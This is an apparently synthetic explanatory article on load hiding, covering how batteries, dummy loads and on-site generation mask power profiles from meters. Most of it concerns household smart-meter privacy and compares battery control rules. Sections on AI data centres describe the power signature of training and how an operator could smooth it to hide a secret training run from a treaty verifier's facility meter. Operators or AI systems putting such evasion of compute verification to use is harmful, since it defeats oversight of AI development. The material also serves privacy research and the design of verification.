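# Hiding what a power load is doing with batteries, dummy loads and on-site generation

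## What a power meter reveals and how a load can be hidden from it

Load hiding means changing the electricity reading at a customer's meter so that it reveals less about what is running behind the meter. Engineers developed it for homes after utilities began replacing meters read once a month with smart meters that record consumption every few minutes or seconds. It now matters for data centres too, because training an artificial intelligence (AI) model makes a whole building's power draw rise and fall in a recognisable way. In both places, the tools are a battery, equipment that runs only to draw power (a dummy load), and on-site generation.

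### Power, energy and the meter

Power is the rate at which energy flows. One watt is one joule per second, and a device that draws one kilowatt for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour. A 2 kW kettle that boils for three minutes uses 0.1 kWh, as does a 100 W lamp left on for an hour, so the two look identical on a bill. They look different on a power profile, which is a plot of power against time. The kettle appears as a narrow, tall block and the lamp as a wide, low one, so anyone with the plot can tell which was on.

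Suppose a computing cluster in a data centre draws 100 MW for 0.7 seconds, drops to 30 MW for 0.3 seconds, and repeats. Its average draw is 79 MW, so in an hour it uses 79 MWh, the same as a cluster that draws a steady 79 MW. Hourly totals can't distinguish the two clusters, but a meter that takes ten readings a second would show the swings almost immediately.

What a meter reveals therefore depends heavily on its sampling interval, the time between readings. Old electromechanical meters only turned a set of dials, and the utility learned the total since the last visit. *Protecting Consumer Privacy from Electric Load Monitoring* (McLaughlin, McDaniel and Aiello, 2011) listed smart meters with intervals of fifteen, five and one minutes, and an in-home monitor that took a reading every second. Those figures are old, but they show the range that matters for a household.

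There is a simple formula for what a slow meter loses. If each reading is the average power over a window of length τ, a regular swing of frequency *f* shrinks in the record by the factor

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi f \tau)}{\pi f \tau}\right|.$$

If a load's power swings once a second, a meter that averages over a tenth of a second records 98% of the swing's height. Averaging over half a second records 64%, and averaging over a full second records none of it, because each reading then covers one complete cycle. A fifteen-minute average records at most 0.04%. The meter must also take more than two readings per cycle to identify the swing's frequency unambiguously.

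Appliances can be identified by the steps they cause in a power reading. McLaughlin and colleagues show three days of readings from a five-bedroom house where, at about seven one evening, somebody used a master switch to turn on a plasma television and home theatre, then turned them off about five seconds later. The profile shows a large spike for the television, smaller rises as the receiver and speakers come on, and a matching drop at the end. If the whole system drew 500 W, those five seconds would add less than 3 W to a fifteen-minute average, which would be too little to notice.

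Non-intrusive load monitoring software works out which appliances are in use from the total load. It looks for pairs of steps, one up and one down by the same amount, and compares them with the known behaviour of appliances. Hart (1992), in *Nonintrusive appliance load monitoring*, described a monitor that does this using only the current and voltage of the total load. In the design on George Hart's page, *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Monitoring*, the instrument plugs into the standard socket of the utility's meter, so it needs no access to the house. In *Residential Energy Monitoring and Computerized Surveillance via Utility Power Flows*, Hart said the technique could help to save energy but warned that it could be abused for surveillance. An observer may not need a library of appliances. In *Private Memoirs of a Smart Meter*, Molina-Markham, Shenoy and colleagues extracted complex usage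 patterns with off-the-shelf statistical methods, without training data or prior knowledge of the household.

### The energy balance

A meter measures the power that crosses one point on a cable. Everything on the customer's side of that point is behind the meter, and the reading is the sum of whatever happens there:

$$u(t) = d(t) + b(t) + w(t) - g(t)$$

Here *u* is the metered power, *d* the true load (the appliances or computers somebody wants to run), *b* the power going into a battery (negative when the battery discharges), *w* the dummy load and *g* the on-site generation. McLaughlin and colleagues use the first two terms on the right, and the other two extend the same power balance.

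The equation has one known quantity and up to four unknown ones. Load hiding works only because an observer cannot solve the equation for *d* without separate knowledge of the battery, the dummy load and the generator. Hiding a load is difficult because these three terms cannot take arbitrary values.

| Term | In a home | In a data centre | Effect on the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charging, *b* | A battery beside the fuse box | Storage in the racks or beside the building | Raises it when charging, lowers it when discharging |
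| Dummy load, *w* | A heater nobody needs | Pointless calculations on the chips | Only raises it |
| On-site generation, *g* | Solar panels | Turbines, fuel cells or solar panels | Only lowers it |

If a house has a steady load of 0.5 kW and an oven adds 3 kW for an hour, a battery can keep the meter at 1 kW throughout by charging at 0.5 kW before the oven comes on and discharging at 2.5 kW while it runs. The battery needs a power rating of at least 2.5 kW and must have 2.5 kWh stored when the oven starts. A battery can meet one of these requirements but not the other. It also has to recharge later, so it changes when the house draws energy from the grid without reducing the total.

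A dummy load could hide the same oven without storage. The household would run a 3 kW dummy load whenever the oven is off, which would keep the reading at 3.5 kW but waste 3 kWh every hour it runs. A generator could also hide the oven by producing 3 kW for exactly the hour of baking. Solar panels would match the oven's draw only by chance, because their output depends on sunlight.

The fourth way to change the reading is to reschedule the true load. In the 2014 work described in *Privacy vs. NILM*, Egarter, Prokop and Elmenreich controlled some household appliances so that their consumption masked the rest. An electric water boiler can heat at moments that cover up a coffee machine or a television and still deliver the usual amount of hot water for about the usual energy. Like a battery, the boiler can take in energy early, but it cannot give electricity back. The researchers acknowledge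 that a household hiding this way becomes harder to predict, which is a drawback for the grid.

### The electrical shape of training and inference

Large AI models train on thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do the arithmetic) at once. In each iteration, every GPU runs its own portion of a batch of data forward through the model to get predictions, then works backward to compute how the model's parameters should change. The GPUs then pool these results over the network so that each gets the same update. None can begin the next iteration until the slowest has finished.

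During the calculation a GPU draws close to its maximum rated power, and during the synchronisation its draw can fall close to idle. Because all the GPUs do this together, the whole building's demand rises and falls in a regular rhythm, called the iteration cadence. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured idle draw of 72.5 W for NVIDIA's H100, a GPU rated at 700 W. If a hundred thousand of these chips went from full power to idle at once, the load would fall by about 63 MW, not counting the servers' other components.

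The best public evidence from frontier-scale jobs comes from the companies that run them. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, August 2025), written by staff of Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, presents a production power trace from a large training job on racks of H100 servers. It also gives the trace's spectrum, which shows how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency. The swings were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or from one every five seconds to three a second. The job's cadence need not have varied across that whole band, because an abrupt, block-shaped swing also produces oscillations at multiples of its basic frequency. A single steady beat therefore appears as several lines in a spectrum.

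The trace shows one job on one generation of hardware, and other sources give slightly different intervals for the beat. Kimpson, Baker and Graham, who study how to detect training from outside, take about one iteration a second as typical; *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) assumes one to ten seconds per iteration. Sources disagree more about how far the power drops. According to *EasyRider* (2026), large clusters may shed 80–95% of their load in a fraction of a second. In Ko and Zhu's model, from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), power in the quiet phase is only about 30% below the peak for training, but about 80% below it for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. Both could be right for different jobs, since engineers try to overlap communication with calculation, with varying success.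 The size of the drop matters greatly to anyone hiding a run because it determines how much power the battery or dummy load has to offset.

Slower interruptions appear on top of the fast beat. Every so often the job saves a copy of the model to disk, called a checkpoint, and the power drops during the save. Faults and restarts also cause drops, but at irregular times.

Inference, the running of a finished model to answer users, has a different power pattern. A request begins with prefill, in which the GPU processes the whole prompt at once, and continues with decode, in which it produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) puts prefill at 80–90% of a GPU's rated maximum power and decode at 40–60%. A single server's power therefore fluctuates a lot, in a pattern that depends mostly on when users send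 requests. In *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), Wang, Singh and colleagues replayed a steady and a bursty stretch of real traffic on the same two GPUs with the same model. Power stayed near its limit during the steady stretch and jumped between roughly 280 W and 1,100 W during the bursty one.

Inference differs most clearly from training when many machines share one meter. If 10,000 GPUs each swing by 500 W in step, the total swings by 5 MW. If they fluctuate by the same amount independently, the total typically fluctuates by only about 50 kW, because independent fluctuations add up as the square root of the number of GPUs. Wilkins and colleagues simulated a site of 240 inference servers and found that variability relative to the mean fell from 0.58 for one server to 0.13 for the site. The remaining variation mainly followed the daily curve of user demand. They assumed that the servers' request streams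 were independent, and correlated bursts would cancel less well. But ordinary serving doesn't make thousands of GPUs pause together every second, which is presumably why the Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) states flatly that inference does not create electrical patterns like those of training.

An inference site's power can also rise and fall in a regular cycle. Wang and colleagues tested servers with a constant 32 requests in flight, replacing each as it finished. Requests that start together and have similar lengths also end together, and the power then repeats with a period of 2.5 to 26 seconds, depending on the model and the hardware. Real traffic tends to break up this cycle, but an operator could probably produce it deliberately.

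The fast, deep power swings in the production trace are characteristic of that kind of synchronous training, and their absence does not prove that nobody is training a model. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from the scores they receive, has become a large part of how developers make reasoning models. Most of its energy goes into generating the answers, which is functionally the same as large-scale inference. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of the open model Olmo 3, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) attributes 87% of the energy used in the last training stages to generation, at an estimated 600 W per GPU. The GPUs that updated the model drew only 130–220 W, because they spent about three quarters of their time waiting. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes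 phases within one update that place different demands on the hardware, so a slower cycle may appear if the same chips alternate between generating and updating.

### Three reasons to change a profile

The oldest reason to hide a load is household privacy. Detailed readings reveal when people are at home, when they eat and when they sleep. *Privacy-Aware Smart Metering* (Giaconi, Gündüz and Poor, 2018) treats managing energy behind the meter as a way to protect such details while still reporting accurate consumption to the grid. McLaughlin and colleagues insist on the same condition. The household changes the power that passes through the meter without falsifying the reading.

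Data centres mostly smooth their power draw to protect the grid. Long transmission lines, neighbouring generators and turbine shafts all have frequencies at which they oscillate easily, and a large load that swings at one of these frequencies can damage equipment. Choukse and colleagues describe an incident in January 2019 in which a faulty generating unit in Florida drove oscillations of about 200 MW until operators took it out of service. The synchronised part of a large training load could be bigger than that. Utilities may therefore limit how fast a site's demand changes, how far it swings, and how much of the swing falls in a critical frequency band. To meet such limits, Choukse and colleagues consider energy storage in the racks, dummy calculations during the quiet phases, and a power floor, which is a chip setting that keeps the draw above a fixed share of the maximum while a job runs.

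The remaining motive is to hide the workload from a verifier, an outside party that checks what a data centre's operator runs there. For example, an operator bound by an international agreement on AI might declare an inference workload and secretly train a model. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) propose looking for the iteration cadence with a facility meter, which measures the supply to the whole site. A verifier can clamp the meter to an incoming cable and secure it against tampering, so the check does not depend on the operator's chips or staff. Their evidence so far comes from simulated power data, not a real facility.

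The same equation governs the house, the grid-friendly cluster and the disguised one, and a battery that smooths a training run's power draw for the utility also smooths what the verifier measures. The three differ in how much smoothing is enough. Choukse and colleagues give the example of a utility that allows a 100 MW job to vary by 10 MW. An operator who meets that limit may still be sending a 10 MW ripple through the verifier's meter, in time with the training run.

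## Using a battery to flatten or randomise a household's load

A battery can hold a meter reading steady only while it is neither full nor empty. *Privacy Measures and Storage Technologies for Battery-Based Load Hiding* (Arzamasov, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2020) puts the average American home's use at about 30 kWh a day, and the batteries tested for load hiding mostly hold between 0.5 and 10 kWh, so they regularly fill up or run out. The published control rules differ mainly in how they handle those moments, which is also when many of the information leaks happen.

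### Best effort: holding the last reading

Kalogridis, Efthymiou and colleagues (2010), in *Privacy for Smart Meters*, proposed mixing grid power with power from a rechargeable battery so that appliances would leave no recognisable trace. Later researchers call their rule "best effort". At each time step the controller compares the household's load with the previous meter reading. If the load is higher, the battery discharges to cover the difference, and if it is lower, the battery charges. The reading stays the same until the battery is too empty, too full or too weak to make up the difference.

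In the version that Arzamasov and colleagues describe, the battery then charges or discharges at its maximum rate. In the other version, it does nothing, and the meter shows the true load.

The table below shows the do-nothing version over an evening. The 1 kWh battery has a power rating of 2 kW and starts half full. The last reading was 0.4 kW, and somebody runs a 1.6 kW heater from 18:15 to 18:45. Battery losses are ignored.

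| Quarter-hour from | True load (kW) | Battery charging (kW) | Meter reading (kW) | Stored at the end (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 18:15 | 2.0 | −1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 18:30 | 2.0 | 0 | **2.0** | 0.1 |
| 18:45 | 0.4 | +1.6 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 19:00 | 0.4 | +1.6 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 19:15 | 0.4 | 0 | **0.4** | 0.9 |

Covering the heater takes 0.4 kWh per quarter-hour. At 18:30 the battery has only 0.1 kWh left, so the reading jumps to the true load of 2.0 kW. The controller then holds that reading after the heater goes off, until the battery has no room for another 0.4 kWh and the true load appears again. On the meter, the heater seems to start 15 minutes late and stop 30 minutes late, but its power draw is exactly right. Monitoring software that looks for matching steps up and down would find it.

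An observer who knows the rule and the battery can infer from the jump at 18:30 that the battery held less than 0.4 kWh, and from the drop at 19:15 that it held more than 0.6 kWh. The battery must therefore have gained at least 0.2 kWh between 18:45 and 19:15, so the true load in that half-hour averaged less than 1.6 kW, although the meter showed 2.0 kW throughout. The observer can conclude that something had already been switched off.

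Charging at the maximum rate doesn't solve this. If the battery recharged at its full 2 kW from 18:30, the meter would show 4 kW, and anyone who knew the rating could subtract it.

### Load levelling: holding a target

Best effort got into trouble in the example because it was holding 0.4 kW, well below what the household used on average that evening. Load levelling, the method of McLaughlin and colleagues, chooses its reading more carefully. Before it starts, the controller takes a sample of the household's past load (a week of it, in their tests) and searches for the lowest constant reading that would have kept the battery within safe limits. It then sets the battery's charging power to the target reading *K* minus the true load:

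$$b(t) = K - d(t)$$

The controller has a steady target and two recovery targets. If the battery falls to 20% of its capacity while the load is above the steady target, the controller switches to a low-recovery target equal to the battery's maximum sustained charging rate, and keeps it until the battery is 80% full. During this time, loads larger than this rate show, but smaller ones stay hidden because charging slows by exactly as much as the load rises.

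If the battery instead reaches 90% charge while the load is below the steady target, the controller has to discharge it without following the load. It first tries a high-recovery target 1 to 5 amperes below the recent load, which is 120 to 600 W at the simulated battery's 120 volts. If that target is too high, it tries a lower one. The controller returns to the steady target when the load rises 5 amperes above the recovery target.

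Each time the controller enters recovery it also corrects the steady target. In the tests, the new target was halfway between the old target and the average load since the last recovery:

$$K_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2}K_{\text{old}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{d}$$

This makes recoveries rarer, but it also makes the reading slowly follow the household's consumption. McLaughlin and colleagues accept that because they designed load levelling to hide what people do from minute to minute. The difference between day and night stayed visible in their results.

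They tested it in simulation, using readings taken every second in four homes in the north-eastern United States during spring 2010. The records covered between 29 and 61 days. The simulated lead-acid battery had a capacity of 6 kWh and could deliver up to 60 amperes, or about 7 kW.

The researchers measured success by counting matching pairs of steps, as monitoring software does. Levelling cut the number of pairs by 94–97%. Some of the remaining pairs were caused by the battery rather than an appliance. The researchers counted only 1.1 to 5.9 real events a day that a monitor could use, depending on the home.

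That figure would be higher if it included steps of less than about 60 W, which made up 93–99% of the real pairs that got through. McLaughlin and colleagues argue that a battery could easily imitate steps this small, but the controller they simulated did not do so. With the small steps included, their tables imply that about 90 to 260 real pairs a day remained visible, out of several thousand before levelling. They also imply that 52–94% of the visible pairs were real, so the claim that real events are hidden among false ones holds only for larger appliances. These probably matter most for privacy, because using a kettle or an oven reveals more about a household than a standby light does.

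The real events that the battery failed to hide were concentrated in low recovery, which took up less than 9% of the time but contained 24–57% of the surviving steps. Some of the biggest loads also stayed visible because they exceeded the target by more than the battery could deliver.

### Stepping: allowing only a few readings

A levelled profile still shows the exact size of a load change whenever the battery fails. According to Man, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Thwarting Nonintrusive Occupancy Detection Attacks from Smart Meters*, stepping was a response to an attack that recovers these changes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing private data disclosures in the smart grid*, introduced it. The controller allows only readings that are multiples of a fixed step β, which it sets to the battery's maximum charging rate. It rounds the load up by charging the battery, or down by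 discharging it:

$$u(t) = \left\lceil \frac{d(t)}{\beta} \right\rceil \beta \quad \text{or} \quad u(t) = \left\lfloor \frac{d(t)}{\beta} \right\rfloor \beta$$

The brackets mean rounding up and rounding down to a whole number. Negishi, Haruta and colleagues (2016), in *Monetary Fair Battery-based Load Hiding Scheme for Multiple Households*, specify that in the special case where the load is already an exact multiple of β, discharging lowers the reading by a whole step.

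With a step of 1 kW, loads of 1.2 kW and 1.9 kW can both appear as either 1 or 2 kW. Knowing the formula does not help an observer tell them apart from a single reading, because rounding removes the difference. The battery's power rating is always sufficient, since the nearest allowed readings are never more than one step from the load.

The controller still has to decide when to round up and when to round down. Arzamasov and colleagues describe several ways:

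- Lazy stepping keeps the reading constant for as long as it can. If the load moves more than one step away from the reading, one version charges when the battery is less than half full and discharges otherwise, while another picks at random.
- Lazy charging rounds up until the battery is full, then down until it is empty. This reduces the number of charging cycles.
- Random charging makes a fresh random choice at every time step.

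If the 1 kWh battery in the example of the evening with the heater were instead rated at 1 kW, lazy stepping could keep the reading at 1 kW from 18:00 to 19:30. The battery would charge at 0.6 kW while the heater is off and discharge at 1 kW while it is on, and the stored energy would stay between 0.15 and 0.65 kWh. Stepping works well here because the household's average load happens to be close to 1 kW. If somebody turned on an oven and the load rose to 3.4 kW, the reading would have to be 3 or 4 kW. Stepping obscures small changes in the load but still reveals its approximate size.

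### Which rule hides the most

None of these rules is best in every case. Arzamasov and colleagues ran seven variants of them on 37 household profiles with four battery specifications, and scored the results with 25 privacy measures. Almost every rule came first in some comparisons and last in others. With a 1.2 kWh battery that could deliver only 0.27 kW, a version of best effort had the best average rank and load levelling was sixth of seven. With a 6.5 kWh battery rated at 5 kW, levelling came first and that version of best effort came last. This makes sense because levelling needs enough storage to sustain its target.

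Man and colleagues found a similar crossover. They estimated how much information changes in the meter reading gave about changes in the load, with batteries from 1 to 10 kWh. A lower score means the load is better hidden. At 1 kWh, lazy stepping scored 0.23 and levelling 0.51. But stepping's score fell by only a third as the battery grew to 10 kWh, and levelling overtook it at 8 kWh.

They then ran an appliance-detection program on a day of data from another dataset, and the result was different. The program's errors were smallest on the stepped profile at every battery size, so stepping protected the household least. Man and colleagues attribute this to large loads, which the program detects best and stepping hardly reduces. One day of data is weak evidence for a ranking, but it does show that a good privacy score need not mean good protection against a particular attack. *Evaluating Privacy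 Measures for Load Hiding* (2024) checked 25 such scores against seven basic requirements, and only five of the scores met six or more.

### What a flattened reading still gives away

A burglar only needs to know whether anybody is home, not which appliances are running. In *Combined Heat and Privacy*, Chen, Irwin and colleagues (2014) tried a very simple attack that marks a home as occupied whenever the average, variance or range of its power exceeds the night-time level. The attack also joins marks less than an hour apart.

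On one day's readings from one home, the attack correctly identified whether the home was occupied 88% of the time without a battery, 85% after load levelling with a 6 kWh battery, and 67% after lazy stepping with a 0.5 kWh battery. The home was occupied for 52% of that day, so always guessing "occupied" would have scored 52%. Levelling barely helped. People use more electricity when they are at home, so the battery tends to run out during the hours it is supposed to hide. Man and colleagues saw both methods fail in the same way on a day of data from a real home.

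One fix is to make the home look busy instead of quiet. Chen's group did this with an electric water heater, and Man and colleagues did it with a battery. The battery's controller runs its own occupancy detector on the true load. When the home seems empty, the battery charges in patterns copied from real appliances, such as a microwave or a printer. The battery also has to discharge at some point, and it does so when somebody is home because the household's own activity already makes the home look busy.

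With a 6 kWh battery, this raised the share of a week that a threshold attack labelled as occupied from 61% to 97%. Three attacks using trained classifiers labelled 88–91% of the week as occupied. The disguise failed three times when the home stayed empty long enough for the battery to fill up, so it would be little use during a two-week holiday.

Peaks are harder to hide, because the reading cannot differ from the true load by more than the battery's power rating. If only a 2 kW battery is available to offset a 7 kW load, the meter reads at least 5 kW. In *Towards Secure Meter Data Analysis via Distributed Differential Privacy*, Liao, Formby and colleagues name leaks at load peaks as the weakness of the schemes that came before stepping.

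More battery power helps flatten a household's load. Sun, Lampe and Wong (2015), in *Combining Electric Vehicle and Rechargeable Battery for Household Load Hiding*, simulated a 10 kWh, 2.5 kW battery, which flattened the load for most of the day but left some sharp spikes. A battery half that size, combined with an electric car, gave a similarly flat profile. The car can help only while plugged in at home, but in the simulation it was home during the morning and evening peaks.

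Most of these simulations also use assumptions that favour the battery. Arzamasov and colleagues point out that researchers usually assume the battery can adjust as often as the meter takes a reading. A faster meter could detect a load coming on before the battery reacts to it. Some meters also record current harmonics, which are distortions in the shape of the alternating current, and these can reveal the type of appliance even if the power is flat.

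### Random charging

A fixed rule can help an observer infer the load from the meter reading. Suppose a controller uses lazy charging with 1 kW steps, and the observer has worked out that the battery is in a charging stretch. If the reading is 2 kW, the controller must have rounded up, so the load is between 1 and 2 kW. If the controller instead rounds up or down at random, the same reading could come from any load between 1 and 3 kW. An observer who knows the full program may still not know which way it rounded.

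The random charging rule that Arzamasov and colleagues tested sets the probability of discharging equal to the fraction of the battery that is full. A battery that is 70% full has a 70% chance of discharging and a 30% chance of charging. This pushes the battery away from both limits, whereas choosing by a fair coin toss would eventually empty or fill it. But the rule also makes the choice depend on how much electricity the household has used recently.

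The controller in Koo, Lin and Bagchi's *PRIVATUS* chooses each quarter-hour's meter reading at random, using a list of probabilities, before the demand is known. The battery then makes up the difference between that reading and the actual load. The reading is therefore statistically independent of the load in that quarter-hour, so the load cannot be worked out from the reading alone.

The battery's limited capacity makes the meter readings depend on the household's use again. In the simulation, the household uses between 0 and 3 units of energy per interval, and the battery holds 20 units. If only 1 unit remains, the controller has to draw at least 2 from the grid in case the household uses 3. If there is room for only 1 more unit, it can draw at most 1 in case the household uses nothing. The reading the controller chooses therefore depends on the battery's level, which depends on everything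 the household has used so far.

Koo and colleagues found that the first version of their controller charged the battery quickly when electricity was cheap and then kept it nearly full. Whenever the household used energy, the controller replaced it straight away, so the load reappeared in the meter readings 15 minutes later. An observer could have recovered the load just by shifting the record by one step.

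Their improved version penalises the controller for letting the battery get close to full or empty too early in each price period. In their simulations, it preserved at least 83% of the observer's uncertainty about the sequence of loads. But they assumed that the load in one interval is independent of the load in the next. Real households give an observer more information, because an appliance such as a dishwasher can run for an hour, so the load in one interval helps predict the load in the next.

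### Why independent noise averages away

Random charging can hide a load very well in one reading and very badly in a thousand. Write the meter reading at step *n* as the true load plus a random error, *u*ₙ = *d*ₙ + *z*ₙ. Suppose that the errors are zero on average, have a standard deviation σ and are independent from one reading to the next. If the load stays the same and an observer averages *N* readings, the errors partly cancel and the typical error of the average is

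$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

A hundred readings therefore reduce the noise to a tenth, and ten thousand reduce it to a hundredth.

With random charging in 1 kW steps, a steady load of 1.3 kW produces readings of either 1 or 2 kW. The battery gains 0.7 kW when the reading is 2 and loses 0.3 kW when it is 1, so its level settles where the gains and losses balance. This happens when the battery charges about 30% of the time, which under the rule above means it is about 70% full. The average reading is then 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3 kW, the true load.

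Nobody can undo the rounding in a single reading, which has a standard deviation of about 0.46 kW in this example. But the average of 100 readings would typically be within 0.05 kW of the true value, and a meter that reports every minute collects that many in less than two hours.

This also works on a load that varies, as long as it repeats. A pump on a timer might add 100 W during the first half of every hour, in a home where random charging and other activity add independent noise with a standard deviation of 500 W. The pump can't be identified from any one reading, but the observer can average the readings from the first halves of the hours and compare them with the average from the second halves. After 2,500 one-minute readings of each, which takes three and a half days, the difference would be about 100 W with a standard error of 14 W. An observer who didn't know the timer's schedule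 could try many periods and look for the one that stands out.

Noise is harder to average out if each error lasts longer. A controller could pick a random offset and keep it for hours, so that neighbouring readings are all wrong in the same direction. This takes far more storage, and the battery's capacity limits how long an offset can last. A 500 W offset moves about 0.008 kWh in or out of the battery in a minute, and 5 kWh in ten hours.

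Flattening a load as regular as the pump takes much less storage than hiding it with noise. The battery could charge at 50 W while the pump is off and discharge at 50 W while it is on. This would remove the pump from every reading and average, using only 0.025 kWh of storage. Randomness is more useful for loads that the controller cannot predict or fully cover.

### What privacy costs the household

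The battery is the biggest expense. Chen and colleagues estimated that 6 kWh of usable lead-acid storage cost $708 a year over its lifetime, which would have raised an average American household's electricity bill by roughly half. They also estimated that the battery and inverter lose 20% or more of the energy stored. One full cycle a day would then waste at least 1.2 kWh daily, or about $53 a year at the 12 cents per kWh they used.

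Load hiding also wears batteries out. McLaughlin and colleagues expected their lead-acid battery, which cost about $1,000, to last only one or two years, so replacing it would cost $42 to $83 a month. Levelling the load moved some consumption to cheaper hours, but under three real tariffs this saved the four homes between $2.49 and $18.67 a month.

Arzamasov and colleagues judge lead-acid batteries unsuitable for this job and favour lithium iron phosphate, a lithium-ion type that tolerates many cycles and can deliver high peak power. In their 2020 survey of household systems, these batteries returned about 85% to 92% of the energy put in, after inverter losses. The purchase price divided by the expected number of cycles was 13 to 39 euro cents per kWh of capacity for each full cycle. Arzamasov and colleagues cite a forecast that prices, which were already falling, would halve between 2018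 and 2030.

Neighbours could also share a battery. Negishi and colleagues designed a controller that tracks how much each home charges and discharges it, so that nobody pays for somebody else's electricity.

Using a battery to hold the meter reading steady also limits how much it can save a household on a time-of-use tariff, because the battery is not free to charge when electricity is cheap and discharge when it is expensive. Sun and colleagues measured this conflict by limiting how far the reading could stray from its daily average. Loosening the limit lowered the bill but made the reading more revealing. Their controller knew the whole day's load in advance, so a real one would probably face a worse trade-off between savings and privacy.

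Koo and colleagues report that a battery can, to some extent, both protect privacy and save money. With a 6.43 kWh battery, their controller achieved 72% of the largest possible saving, worth about $16 a month. However, the simulation ignored battery losses. Wear alone would cost about €24 a month with one full cycle a day, even at the lowest lithium-ion figure in the 2020 survey. At those prices, the saving would have helped to pay for a battery but wouldn't have justified buying one.

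Both of those controllers need to know in advance either the household's load for the day or the probabilities of different loads. In *Cost-Effective and Privacy-Preserving Energy Management for Smart Meters*, Yang, Chen and colleagues use dynamic programming, which breaks a long sequence of decisions into smaller ones, to let the household choose a balance between privacy and its electricity bill.

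More recent controllers use reinforcement learning to balance the electricity bill against privacy. The software tries different charging decisions on recorded or simulated days, and each gets a score that combines the bill with a penalty for how much the meter reading reveals. Over many days it adjusts its decisions to improve the score. A household that cares more about privacy can increase the weight of the penalty.

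This removes the need for an exact model of the household, but a penalty only discourages leaks on average, so a controller with a good overall score may still expose the load on an unusual day. The controller also learns to counter the particular measure or attack used in training, and a different attack may still succeed. The savings can be misleading too, because a controller can make one day's bill look low by ending the day with less charge in the battery than at the start. Sun and colleagues therefore required the battery to finish each day at its starting level.

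## When two power profiles count as indistinguishable

Whether a battery hides a load depends on the observer, who might be a burglar looking for an empty house or a verifier checking a declared workload. Researchers have defined privacy in ways that suit different observers, and a battery that hides a load almost perfectly by one definition can fail completely by another. Giaconi and colleagues found no wide agreement on which definition is best.

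### Telling two workloads apart

The definition closest to a verifier's problem concerns a guess. An observer knows that either workload A or workload B is running, considers them equally likely, and sees a meter record *y*. If P_A(*y*) and P_B(*y*) are the probabilities of that record under each workload, the observer does best by picking the workload that makes the record more probable. The chance of being right is then

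$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_y \max\{P_A(y),P_B(y)\}=\frac{1}{2}(1+\mathrm{TV}),\qquad \mathrm{TV}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P_A(y)-P_B(y)|.$$

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if both workloads produce every record with the same probability, and 1 if they have no possible record in common. At a distance of 0.1, the best observer guesses right 55% of the time. No method can do better, including monitoring software that nobody has written yet. Two workloads are indistinguishable when the best observer's success rate stays close to 50% for as long as the observer collects readings.

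Li, Oechtering and Gündüz (2018), in *Privacy against a Hypothesis Testing Adversary*, used real household data to estimate how often two types of dishwasher draw each of four power levels:

| Power | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 W | 25.3% | 16.0% |
| 200 W | 36.8% | 5.8% |
| 500 W | 0% | 23.2% |
| 1,200 W | 38.0% | 55.0% |

The total variation distance is 0.40, so an observer with a single reading can identify the dishwasher's type correctly 70% of the time. A reading of 500 W identifies type B with certainty, because type A never draws 500 W. Type B has only a 0.5% chance of never drawing 500 W in 20 independent readings. Real dishwashers stay in one mode for minutes, so 20 readings in quick succession would give the observer less information than 20 independent ones.

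A verifier can accuse an honest operator (a false alarm) or let a hidden workload through (a miss), and it probably cares more about avoiding one of these mistakes than the other. *Smart Meter Data Privacy* (2020) describes the standard way to handle this, the Neyman–Pearson test. The observer sets a maximum false-alarm probability, then makes misses as rare as possible within that limit. To do this, the observer divides the probability of the measured profile with a hidden workload by its probability without one, and compares the ratio with a threshold.

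### Imitating a workload, or changing both

An operator can make workload A pass for workload B by reshaping A's power profile to match B's and leaving B's unchanged. Alternatively, the operator can reshape both profiles to match a third that neither workload would produce naturally.

Suppose workload A alternates between 0 and 2 kW every minute and workload B draws a steady 1 kW. To make A look like B, a battery has to charge and discharge at 1 kW. If both are instead changed to a profile that alternates between 0.5 and 1.5 kW, a 0.5 kW battery is enough for either. Allowing both to change never requires a more powerful battery than changing only A, since B can still be left as it is.

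The shared profile works only if the observer accepts it as normal for B. An observer who knows that B usually draws a steady 1 kW would notice the swings and ask questions. But if most data centres smooth their power for the grid's sake, a smoothed profile is not suspicious in itself, and an operator has much more freedom to choose one.

The requirements also depend on which type is being imitated. Making a type B dishwasher look like type A requires suppressing every 500 W reading, since a single one would reveal its type. The reverse requires producing such readings, but leaving out a few carries little risk.

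Li, Oechtering and Gündüz let the controller change the readings under both workloads, and show that it needn't be told which workload is running. It can hold the reading constant for a short learning period, identify the workload from the true load, and then switch to the rule for that workload. In the long run, this protects at least as well as the best rule that is given the workload from the start but bases each reading only on the current load. Their proof assumes a limit on the average change to the load, like the limit imposed by a second energy source with plenty of storage. A small battery does not fit that assumption.

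### Leakage rate and differential privacy

Leakage rate measures how much the readings reveal about the true load on average. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss that nearly always comes up heads has an entropy close to 0. The mutual information between the load *X* and the reading *Y* is the amount by which seeing *Y* reduces the uncertainty about *X*:

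$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y).$$

In *Smart Meter Privacy Using a Rechargeable Battery*, Varodayan and Khisti divided the mutual information between the whole load record and the whole meter record by the number of time steps. They preferred this to earlier scores because it requires no assumptions about how the observer analyses the data.

Differential privacy is a worst-case guarantee. It starts from a list of changes to hide, such as one use of an oven. A random control rule is ε-differentially private if, for any two loads *x* and *x′* that differ by such a change, and any set of readings *R*,

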